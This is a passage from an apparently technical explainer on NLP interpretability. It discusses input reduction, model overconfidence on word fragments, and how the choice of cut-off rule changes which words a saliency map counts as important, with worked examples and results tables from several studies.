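| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

(F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.) The workers clearly preferred the fragments only in VQA, and for entailment they preferred the random cuts.

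"Neutral" is a natural guess for anyone who can't relate a stray word to the premise, so the small drop for neutral pairs doesn't mean that those fragments kept their meaning. Such guessing would also explain why accuracy on entailment fell below the one in three expected from chance. The figure for contradictions may partly reflect reasonable fragments, because one word is sometimes enough to contradict a premise, as "sleeping" would be for a couple dancing in the street.

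### Confidence on fragments

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a high probability on complete texts but never rewards low confidence on a fragment. They compare the fragments to "rubbish examples" in image research, such as pictures of pure noise that a classifier confidently assigns to a class. To test whether overfitting was a cause, they repeated input reduction with versions of the SQuAD model saved after each round of training. The earlier versions gave similar results, which suggests that stopping training sooner would not help.

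Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, tested the effect of training on complete texts. They trained a model on strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by an equals sign and a final digit that gave the majority. A model given only a few of the 17 digits should be unsure of the majority. The model trained on complete strings still gave one answer a high probability, while a second model, trained with digits missing at random, gave probabilities that reflected the uncertainty. Both models predicted complete strings equally well, so a test on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the difference.

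Input reduction also favors confident predictions. With leave-one-out scores, deleting the lowest-scoring word is the same as choosing the deletion that leaves confidence highest. The procedure deletes words with negative scores first, and each of these deletions raises confidence. Because it repeats this choice at every step, it selects the final fragment for high confidence, so that fragment is weak evidence of the model's confidence on fragments in general.

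*On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated input reduction with two newer models, the pretrained transformers BERT and XLNet. SQuAD questions still shrank on average from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases. But when Longpre and colleagues cut the questions at random to the same lengths, BERT's F1 fell from 87.74 to 26.42. People scored 26.5 on a sample of 100 randomly cut questions. BERT therefore seems to have had no special ability to answer from arbitrary fragments, and its answers survived on the reduced questions because input reduction selected fragments that preserved them.

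Longpre and colleagues dispute that overconfidence explains the fragments. They argue that pretrained transformers give more reliable probabilities on unfamiliar data than older networks do, so the transformers' fragments should have been longer and easier to understand if overconfidence were the cause. But the evidence for this reliability comes from real texts of unfamiliar kinds, and a model can be well calibrated on those and still be overconfident on two-word questions. The 85% figure is a sign of such overconfidence, though the search accounts for some of it.

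Their stronger evidence is that the fragments contain useful information. They reduced questions with a model trained on one dataset and gave the fragments to a model trained on another. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between random cuts and full questions. Feng and colleagues had similarly found that a network of a different design made the same prediction for 81.3% of 150 SNLI fragments. A model can evidently pick up cues in a fragment that people don't notice. The human experiment can't rule this out, because the search chose words to preserve only the model's answer.

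### How the scores shift after a deletion

The intermediate steps are often more informative than the final fragment. In the question about where the Broncos practised, the first word removed is the team's name. The table shows the model's confidence in where the answer begins and ends.

| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
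| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The answer, "Stanford University", is the same in every row. Feng and colleagues say that confidence stays high throughout, but it drops by about half when "Where" is removed, so the model did respond to losing the question word. Confidence showed no such drop when "Broncos" was removed, although the passage also gives the Panthers' practice site. The wording may have helped the model keep its answer, because in the passage the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, while the Panthers "used" a practice facility.

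In another example, the passage describes a coffee company that won a free television commercial in a competition, and the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score in the question, but it has the lowest once "QuickBooks" is deleted too. The answer stays the same, yet a reader who saw the two saliency maps would draw opposite conclusions about how important "advertisement" is.

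Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. If the second derivatives of the output are large, deleting a word can barely change the output but still rearrange the scores. The "advertisement" map used leave-one-out, though, so the problem isn't limited to gradient-based scores.

For leave-one-out, the size of the shift has a simple formula. Let f(x) be the output for the full text, f(x − i) the output without word i, and f(x − i − j) the output without both i and j. The score of word i is f(x) − f(x − i) before the deletion of word j and f(x − j) − f(x − i − j) afterwards. The score therefore falls by

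f(x) − f(x − i) − f(x − j) + f(x − i − j)

This is the interaction between the two words. If the output is a weighted sum of the words, the interaction is zero for every pair, so deleting one word never changes another word's score. The formula is also symmetric in i and j, so deleting "advertisement" first would have lowered the score of "QuickBooks" by the same amount.

A map can therefore change as words are removed without being faulty. The classifier in the earlier example needs either "superb" or "delightful", so both words score zero in the full review. Once one of them is removed, the other decides the prediction, and its score should rise. The new map is as accurate as the old one, but neither is a permanent set of weights.

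### The score, the model or the input

The low score for "Broncos" was correct, since the model made the same prediction without the word. Approximation error probably isn't the cause either, since leave-one-out would have selected the same words.

Expecting the important words to survive goes beyond what the scores measure. The surviving words are enough to produce the prediction on their own, but the model may have relied on other words when given the full text. A classifier must also label every input. If a sentiment classifier labels an empty text "positive", many positive reviews could shrink to almost nothing, and the last word left would be there by accident. In that case, a short fragment is weak evidence of a fault unless the model is also highly confident.

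In the Broncos example, the model is at fault, at least at the first step. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is close to a normal question with a word missing, as a hurried user might type it, and a good model should become less confident in its answer. But "Where did practice Super?" is unlike anything in the training data, and it is unclear what a good model should do with it. Hase and colleagues object to deletion because the output on such inputs depends on arbitrary things like the initial weights. Their objection is stronger here than for the removal of a single word.

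The fragments are less arbitrary than that objection suggests. Longpre and colleagues trained ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting point and compared their fragments in pairs. The overlap averaged 57.1%, against 13.8% for random fragments of the same lengths. The models had learned similar cues from the same data, although much of each fragment still varied between models.

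This makes input reduction more useful for finding faults than for explaining predictions. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used it to look for the causes of errors in BERT-based sentiment classifiers, and noted that it works only if the model's confidence is meaningful on unseen inputs. Evidence from BERT suggests that this condition often fails. It is safer to read the deletions in order and look for the first one that should have changed the prediction but didn't.

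### Training a model to be less certain

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by fine-tuning the models on their own fragments. They reduced every training example and then maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over the original examples x with their correct labels y and rewards correct predictions. The second runs over the fragments x̃ and rewards high entropy H in the predicted probabilities. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the model learns to make less confident predictions on fragments. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

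Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, with the largest difference a rise from 77.41% to 78.03% on SQuAD. Input reduction then stopped earlier:

| Task | Fragment length before | Fragment length after | Human accuracy before (%) | Human accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 2.27 | 4.97 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | | |
| – entailment | | | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| – neutral | | | 52.66 | 50.50 |
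| – contradiction | | | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on inputs randomly cut to the same lengths did not produce longer fragments, so the choice of fragments used for fine-tuning mattered.

Fine-tuning succeeded only partly. People still did far worse on the SQuAD fragments than on the full questions, where they scored 80.58. Their accuracy was still no better than guessing on entailment pairs and fell slightly on neutral pairs. We would also expect longer fragments from a model that has just been trained to be unsure about short ones. The new fragments also describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

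Longpre and colleagues found that a similar penalty made BERT's fragments easier for people to understand but did not consistently improve the model in other ways. People could answer 43.5% of the new fragments exactly, up from 32.0%. F1 on datasets from other sources fell by an average of 2.7 points, though the effect varied widely between datasets. Robustness to misleading passages improved by 3.1 points for the model trained on SQuAD but fell slightly on average.

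### Large language models

A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated input reduction on a large language model. Several studies do something similar, but each changes an essential part of the procedure.

Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, shorten prompts by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. They rank the tokens once and delete the rest together, without rescoring. Their analysis shows the risk in this. If each score limits the harm from deleting that token alone, up to a constant C, and no interaction between two tokens adds more than γ, then the harm from deleting a set of q tokens is at most

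C × (sum of their scores) + γ q(q − 1) / 2

The last term counts pairs of deleted tokens. Deleting 2 tokens gives one pair, but deleting 20 gives 190, so many deletions that are harmless on their own can have a large combined effect. Rescoring after each deletion, as input reduction does, would detect such effects along the way.

The scores in *FrugalPrompt* come from a small BERT model, but the shortened prompts go to much larger models. For sentiment classification with OpenAI's o3-mini, keeping the highest-scoring tokens worked with one scoring method, GlobEnc, and failed with another, DecompX. Accuracy was about 96% on full texts. With GlobEnc, it was 93.2% on the highest-scoring half of the tokens and 62.6% on the lowest-scoring half. With DecompX, it was 64.1% on the highest-scoring half, 69.6% on the lowest-scoring half and 89.3% on a random half. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge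 that they did not verify whether BERT's scores reflect which tokens matter to the larger models.

Two other studies shorten the prompt's instructions or worked examples without changing the text that the model judges. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) delete tokens to improve accuracy rather than to preserve one prediction, and the resulting prompts are often what they call "gibberish". Shortening one instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. Wang, Hu and Bing found that importance scores did not reliably show which tokens to delete, so they used a trial-and-error search.

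Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, also work without importance scores. They delete chunks of a worked example that shows how to translate programming requests into logical formulas, and keep a deletion if the model's output on two test cases stays the same. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. Labels and logical expressions survived more often than notes on how the requests were related. The remnants make more sense than "did", but the example was meant to demonstrate a format, so one would expect the format to survive.

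Recent models can also be very sensitive to missing words. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from questions by part of speech, starting with function words such as prepositions and eventually leaving only nouns and numbers. Accuracy collapsed as more words were removed for all eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the words were chosen without regard to the model's output, and BERT also did badly on fragments that weren't selected for it. To learn whether current models are as confident as older ones on selected fragments, researchers would have to delete words from the text itself, rescore with the same model after each deletion, and compare the results with random deletions.

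## Choosing which words count as important

Input reduction ends with a set of words, but it has to run the classifier again after every deletion. A more common way to get a set is to score the words once and keep those with the highest scores. This takes a rule for where to stop, and the scores don't supply one. Suppose the words of a six-word text have these invented scores, which add up to 1:

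| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Depending on the rule, an analyst would keep anything from no words to four.

| Rule | Words kept |
|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.3 | 1 |
| The two highest scores | 1, 4 |
| Score above the mean (0.167) | 1, 4 |
| Score more than two standard deviations above the mean (0.357) | none |
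| The two neighbouring words with the highest total | 3, 4 |
| Score of at least 0.1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| The fewest words that make up 80% of the total | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Leave-one-out scores don't determine how many words the classifier needs, so the drop from 0.29 to 0.12 doesn't show that the two words above it are enough. For example, a classifier might add up the scores of the words present and predict "positive" if the total reaches some limit. Deleting a word lowers the total by that word's score, so leave-one-out gives the same six numbers whatever the limit is. With a limit of 0.25, word 1 is enough for the prediction. With a limit of 0.5, it takes words 1 and 4, and with a limit of 0.9, it takes five words.

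### The rules in use

The effect of a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Wallace and colleagues divide each word's score by the total for the sentence and count the words that reach 0.05. If all the scores are positive, the average share is 0.1 in a ten-word sentence and 0.025 in a forty-word one, so words in short sentences reach the threshold more easily than words in long ones. Their test sentences averaged 20.23 words, so the threshold is almost exactly the average share for a sentence of that length.

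A threshold can also vary from text to text. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) keeps the features that score more than one standard deviation above the input's mean score. In the example, this threshold is 0.262, which keeps words 1 and 4.

Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring words, where k is a number or a percentage of the text. It uses only the ranking, so it can compare methods fairly even when their scores have very different scales. But it always returns k words, even if none matters much or twice as many do. A variant keeps the k consecutive words with the highest total score. This gives a readable phrase but can leave out the highest-scoring word, as with word 1 in the example.

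Signed scores also require a choice between ranking words by value and ranking them by absolute value. A top-k list sorted from positive to negative would omit "skip", which scored −0.83 in a favourable review, although few words in that review affected the network more. Sorting by absolute value would include it, but the list would then mix words that support the prediction with words that count against it.

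### Training a second classifier on the kept words

One way to give a chosen set of words a definite meaning is to build a classifier that sees nothing else. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call their version of this FRESH. It has three steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts and use it only to score the words.
2. Keep the top k words of each text, or the best span of k words, and discard the rest.
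3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts, and use this one to make the predictions.

The scores come either from gradients or from the attention weights of the marker that BERT places at the start of a text. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the explanation is about the second. Jain and colleagues set k to the average share of the text that people had marked, rounded to the nearest 10%, or to 20% if nobody had marked the dataset. The table shows the second classifier's F1 score, averaged over the classes.

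| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Attention, top-k | Attention, span | Gradient, top-k | Gradient, span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
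| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In Jain and colleagues' table, the span is ahead of top-k in five of the ten comparisons and behind in three, although they say that top-k seems to do a bit better. The size of k matters more than the choice between the two. On SST, where the sentences average 17 words, 20% is three or four words, and the classifier loses at least 9 points. On Movies, the loss is 1 or 2 points, but 30% of an average test review is about 240 words, which still leaves the reader with a lot to search through.

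The 30% figure also depends on whose marks are counted. In the Movies data, people marked 31% of the words in the test reviews but only 9% in the training reviews. If the researchers had set k from the training reviews, the explanations would have been about a third as long.

FRESH normally keeps the same percentage of words from every text. Jain and colleagues also tried a global cut-off, which ranks the words of the whole dataset together, so some texts keep more than others. They report no significant difference between the two. But in five of their comparisons, all using spans, the global cut-off did worse with p-values below 0.05, by up to 4.3 points on AGNews.

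#### What the guarantee covers

Jain and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. The second classifier never receives the discarded words, so they can't have influenced how it classified the text it was given. This holds however complex the classifier is, and no importance score comes with a comparable guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the first classifier. Someone who wants to know why a system already in use rejected an application would get an explanation of a different system, which gives different answers on some texts. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the second classifier used all of the words it received. Jain and colleagues point out that FRESH can't narrow those words down further or show how the classifier uses them.

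They also acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected those words. This gap is serious because the first classifier reads the whole text, so its choice of words can itself carry information about the label. In an extreme case, it might rank "the" first in every positive review and "a" first in every negative one. The second classifier would then learn to predict "positive" from "the". A reader would be given "the" as the explanation, and it would be the only word the second classifier received, but the evidence that decided the label would be in the discarded text.

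#### What people made of the extracts

To find out whether the extracts made sense to people, Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the label from each extract and rate, from 1 to 5, how easy it was to read. They used 100 texts from each of two datasets, with three workers per text.

| Extract | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
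| Marked by people | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| Random words | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |
| Random span | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| FRESH, top-k | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| FRESH, span | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |

FRESH's spans gave the highest accuracy of the automatic extracts, but random spans of the same length did nearly as well. On the Movies dataset, accuracy on randomly chosen words was 0.65 when they were scattered and 0.84 when they were next to each other. Choosing the span by its scores added only 8 points more. Much of what makes these explanations look reasonable therefore comes from the rule for selecting words rather than the scores.

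### Taking the number of words from annotations

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) follows DeYoung and colleagues in setting k to the average number of words marked in a dataset. Its comparison covers twelve existing methods and three datasets, with k set to 3 for SST-2 (film-review sentences), 9 for HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and 15 for CoLA (sentences with grammatical errors). Words with negative scores never count as important.

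Selecting a fixed number of top-scoring words, such as three, based on how many a person would mark assumes that a classifier relies on about that many words in every text. The number can differ from a person's and vary between texts. A model that has learned a one-word shortcut needs only that word, while three may be far too few for a model that weighs many weak cues.

The annotations may not be human either. In the appendix, Mihaila computes k on the training texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, annotated those texts for SST-2 and CoLA, so only the HateXplain figure clearly comes from human annotations.

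On CoLA, where each method selected its top 15 words, five of the twelve methods found every annotated word, but only about 21.5% of the words they selected were annotated. This is probably because most of the sentences have no more than 15 words, so the top 15 is the whole sentence. These figures also imply that the test sentences contain at most about three annotated words each (0.215 × 15), so 15 can't be the typical number of annotated words. Selecting every word would give an F1 score of about 0.355, and all twelve methods scored between 0.323 and 0.356, so the comparison shows almost nothing about how well they rank words.

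Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, is a small network trained on annotated texts to predict the probability that a person would mark a token, using 24 of BERT's attention weights. It doesn't use k. It keeps every token with a probability above 0.5, or the most probable token if none passes. ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three datasets, including 0.468 on CoLA. On SST-2 it scored 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the next best method, but its precision and recall imply that it selected nearly three times as many words as the other methods.

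F1 depends on both the quality of the ranking and the choice of cut-off. Mihaila also reports a measure that needs no cut-off, the probability that a randomly chosen annotated word scores higher than a randomly chosen unannotated one. By this measure, ExpNet came first only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two datasets. At least part of ExpNet's lead in F1 therefore probably comes from a better cut-off.

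### How the cut-off changes agreement with people

Boggust and colleagues compare the features that a model relies on with those that people consider relevant, to help analysts find suspicious predictions among thousands. Let S be the set of features kept from the saliency map and G the set that people marked. They compute three measures:

- IoU, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either
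- ground truth coverage, the share of G that is also in S
- saliency coverage, the share of S that is also in G

Suppose people marked words 1, 4 and 5 in the six-word example. Each row of the next table applies a different rule to the same scores.

| Rule | Words kept | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1, 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
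| Best span of 2 | 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| At least 0.1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Keep everything | 1–6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Boggust and colleagues use these measures to sort predictions into eight patterns. A correct prediction with high saliency coverage and low ground truth coverage is a "sufficient subset", in which the model relied on part of what people marked. The reverse is "context dependent", in which the model also relied on surrounding material. The example would be a sufficient subset with a threshold of 0.3, but context dependent with a threshold low enough to keep everything, even though the model is unchanged. High and low coverage are also separated by cut-offs, which Boggust and colleagues advise choosing from the distribution of the scores.

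They tested the effect on photographs of vehicles, using seven saliency methods and thresholds from the top 5% to the top 75% of features. As the threshold became stricter, IoU and ground truth coverage fell and saliency coverage rose. They describe their approach as robust to the choice of rule because the patterns appear under many rules, but they warn against comparing numbers from different rules or saliency methods. A claim that a model agrees with people "70% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

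The choice can affect whether people trust a model. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the output of a network that classifies skin lesions, using the five image regions with the highest positive scores. The dermatologist tolerated a few predictions based on the surrounding skin or on other objects, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were. That judgment may well have been right, since some objects appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. Still, the number of such predictions depends on the decision to keep five regions, which Boggust and colleagues call naive.

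For text, they used beer reviews with separate ratings for aroma, appearance and other aspects, and based the cut-off on the model's confidence. Starting with the highest-scoring word, they added words until the model made its original prediction with 85% confidence, a threshold that is itself arbitrary. The number of words varies from review to review, but the set has a clear meaning because those words alone are enough for the model to make its prediction at that confidence.

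### A different length for each text

In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) choose how many words to count as important separately for each text. Their method scores the words once, then masks the top word, the top two, and so on up to a limit N. It keeps the number of words whose masking changes the model's output probabilities most. N is 10% of the text for Evidence Inference and 20% for the other three datasets.

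For many texts, the method chose fewer than N words. The average length fell from 20% to 16% on SST and AGNews, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. The method picks the length that moves the output furthest, so in these texts masking one more of the "important" words brought the output closer to the original again. Such a word may have supported another class once the higher-ranked words were masked.

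For each text, the same procedure can choose the scoring method and whether to use top-k or a span. The table compares the best fixed settings for top-k with two flexible versions. Higher values are better in all columns because the researchers rescaled ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency to run from 0 to 1.

| Measure and dataset | All fixed | Flexible length | Flexible length, method and type |
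|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, SST | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Comprehensiveness, MultiRC | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Comprehensiveness, AGNews | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Comprehensiveness, Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency, SST | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency, MultiRC | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Sufficiency, AGNews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Sufficiency, Evidence Inference | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

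Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that their explanations are more comprehensive despite being shorter. But their method selects words by almost the same effect that comprehensiveness measures, so giving it more options almost guarantees a gain. Most of the gain came from choosing the scoring method separately for each text. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and flexible length alone lowered it on all four datasets, as one would expect from shorter extracts.

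The procedure also still requires a limit set by hand. For the review "It's just incredibly dull," a fixed length of 20% keeps only "incredibly", while the flexible version keeps "incredibly dull". The second explanation is clearly better, but the researchers had raised the limit N to 40% for this example. At the usual 20%, the flexible version couldn't have kept both words either.

### Scores with fewer words above the threshold

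Wallace and colleagues take another route and keep the threshold fixed while changing what the scores measure. They suspect that ordinary leave-one-out highlights too many words because a network's confidence reacts to irrelevant changes. Their alternative asks how well the training data supports a prediction. It works as follows:

1. Run every training text through the trained network and save the vectors that each layer produces, along with the predicted class.
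2. Run the new text through the network and find the 75 training texts with the most similar vectors at each layer.
3. Compute the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class. This share is called conformity.
4. Delete each word in turn and record the fall in conformity.

Predicting from the neighbours barely changed accuracy, which was 86.6% on SST compared with 86.7% for the original network. With the threshold of 0.05, ordinary leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.79 words per sentence, compared with 5.32 for gradient-times-input and 3.65 for conformity.

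Conformity may highlight fewer words partly because of how it is calculated, so fewer highlighted words doesn't mean better scores. The network has five layers that supply neighbours, 375 in total, and deleting a word changes conformity only if it changes how many of these neighbours have the predicted class. Smaller effects count as exactly zero, while confidence moves at least slightly after almost any deletion. Conformity therefore has something like a built-in cut-off, which depends on the number of neighbours and how densely the training texts are packed. Wallace and colleagues say that their results hold for other numbers of neighbours.

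Their test with "terribly" before words of praise is some evidence of improvement. With conformity, the word's average rank was 7.9, whereas the other two methods ranked it the most negative word or close to it. If these reviews are about as long as the average sentence, 7.9 is a little below the middle, which would fit a score near zero. The method seems to have stopped scoring "terribly" as criticism without scoring it as strengthening the praise. But if the system still predicts from the network's ordinary confidence, and "terribly" lowers that confidence, the older scores describe the system better.

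Wallace and colleagues also looked at how the two methods ranked words known to give away the label in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. These giveaways come from how people wrote the sentences. "No", for example, is typical of contradictions. Its average rank in such pairs was 2.53 with conformity and 5.74 with confidence, so an analyst who looked only at the top three words would usually find it with conformity and miss it with confidence. "Nobody" came first every time with both methods. The ranks suggest that the network had learned these patterns, although a word can be typical of a label in the data without the network relying on it.

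The drawback of conformity is that sometimes no word in a redundant review passes the threshold. Top-k would hide this problem by returning k words however small their scores were. An empty set is at least a sign that single deletions can't explain the prediction.

### Searching for a sufficient set directly

One can also skip the scores and search for the smallest set of words that produces the prediction. An exact search is feasible only for short texts. Vafa and colleagues approximate it with greedy rationalization, which works in the opposite direction to input reduction. It starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the original prediction, until the model makes that prediction. If three words are enough in a 20-word text, the search takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 model runs.

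The main advantage of the greedy search over a ranking is that it evaluates each new word together with those already chosen. In the earlier review with "superb" and "delightful", either word is enough for a positive prediction, so the search selects one and stops. A ranking may place both at the top, although the second adds nothing to the first, or give both a score of zero.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on language models and translation, but not on text classifiers. They compared it with adding words in order of importance, as ranked by various scores, until the model made its prediction. In one test, GPT-2 completed statements, such as one naming a country's capital, with an irrelevant sentence placed in the middle. The other test used passages in which people had identified the words they needed to guess the last word.

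| Order in which words are added | Words needed, capitals and similar | Words needed, passages | Agreement with people (IoU), passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 60.2 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-times-input | 38.0 | 68.3 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 62.8 | 0.12 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 48.7 | 0.20 |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 17.9 | 0.25 |

On 40 of the simpler examples, Vafa and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the shortest possible sets. The greedy sets were on average 1.2 times as long as these, and the gradient-times-input sets were 7.4 times as long. After five words, however, the attention ranking matched people's judgments better than the greedy search did. It placed relevant words near the top, but the model needed dozens more to reach its prediction.

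Greedy rationalization relies on the model's output for a handful of isolated words, and models tend to be unreliable on such inputs. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on texts with words missing at random, so the explanation describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. They found that fine-tuning didn't harm the model's predictions on complete texts.

For a classifier, the stopping rule would cause a further problem. With only two classes, a nearly neutral word can be enough. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "film" on its own a 0.55 probability of "positive", and "not" and "bad" much less. The search would explain the prediction for "not a bad film" with the word "film" and stop. Requiring 85% confidence, as in the beer reviews, would rule this out but bring back a threshold. Methods designed for classifiers often use a penalty instead and choose the set S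 that minimises

λ|S| − log p(y | S)

where |S| is the number of words and p(y | S) the probability of the label given those words alone. Adding a word is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability by more than λ. With λ = 0.1, each word has to multiply the probability by at least 1.105. A large λ can even leave the set empty. A direct search thus moves the cut-off from the scores to the output, where it is easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose it.

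The search also misses some words that matter. In the review with "superb" and "delightful", it would return only one of them, and which one might depend on a tiny difference in probability.

### When readers choose the cut-off themselves

If a saliency map has no cut-off, readers decide by eye which words count, and the colour scale influences their decision. In the six-word example, dividing each score by the highest gives word 1 the full colour, word 4 about 94% and word 3 about 39%. Dividing each score by the total gives 31%, 29% and 12%, so only words 1 and 4 would stand out, and both would be pale. The first scale also makes every text appear to have a decisive word, even when the highest score is 0.01. In Wallace and colleagues' maps, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a light blue or light red tint, so their word counts are roughly the number of words a reader would see as coloured.

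Boggust and colleagues note that analysts who read heatmaps one at a time rely only on their perception and prior beliefs, and often look at just a few examples chosen ad hoc. One researcher had skimmed the beer reviews this way in a large unsorted file. When the same reviews were grouped by how their heatmaps overlapped with the human annotations, the researcher quickly found predictions about a beer's appearance that rested on the single word "beautiful", as well as reviews with incomplete annotations, which had gone unnoticed.

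People also misread the shading. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rate how important words in shaded sentences had been to a model. Although the shading showed each word's importance, irrelevant properties such as word length still affected the ratings. Showing the scores as bar charts reduced some of these distortions.

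In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), the same group found that the shading of adjacent words also changes how important a word seems. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and whether the two words formed a phrase. Two readers with the same map may therefore disagree about which words mattered. A reader who sees "not" and "bad" shaded may treat them as a unit, even though each word has its own score.

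## Why the scores do not determine a rule

A classifier that only adds up points for each word can give "not" and "good" exactly the same scores in a negative review as a classifier in which "not" reverses "good". Seeing both words shaded therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned how negation works.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

Let n be 1 when "not" is in the text and 0 when it isn't, and let g be the same for "good". Two invented classifiers compute a logit for the class "negative", and predict that class when the logit is above 0:

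A = 4ng − 2g

B = 4n + 2g − 4

In A, "good" lowers the logit by 2 on its own but raises it by 2 when "not" is also present. In B, each word adds a fixed amount whatever else the text contains, and "good" always counts towards "negative". With two words, there are four possible texts:

| Text | Logit in A | Logit in B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | −4 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| good | −2 | −2 |
| not good | 2 | 2 |

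Deleting "not" from "not good" lowers the logit from 2 to −2 in both classifiers, so its leave-one-out score is 4. Deleting "good" lowers the logit from 2 to 0, for a score of 2.

Gradient-times-input gives the same result if we treat n and g as embeddings with a single entry. The gradient of A is 4g for "not" and 4n − 2 for "good", which equal 4 and 2 when both words are present. The gradients of B are 4 and 2 for every input. Since n and g are both 1, multiplying by the input leaves these values unchanged.

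The two classifiers differ only on the empty text, which neither method evaluates. A equals B + 4(1 − n)(1 − g). The extra term is zero if either word is present, and its gradient is zero at "not good". Yet adding "good" to an empty text lowers the logit by 2 in A and raises it by 2 in B. An analyst therefore can't tell from these scores whether "good" counts as praise when "not" is absent.

Integrated gradients does separate A from B, because its scores also depend on the output for the baseline. With the empty text as the baseline, "not" and "good" score 2 and 0 in A, and 4 and 2 in B. SHAP gives the same scores here. It averages a word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. In A, "good" lowers the logit by 2 if it is added first and raises it by 2 if it is added second. The average is 0, so the score does not show that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

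A third classifier, C = 2n, ignores "good" and also gets scores of 2 and 0 from integrated gradients. Leave-one-out distinguishes A from C, because it gives C's words scores of 2 and 0, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. Using both methods rules out more candidates than using either alone, but not all of them.

### More texts than scores

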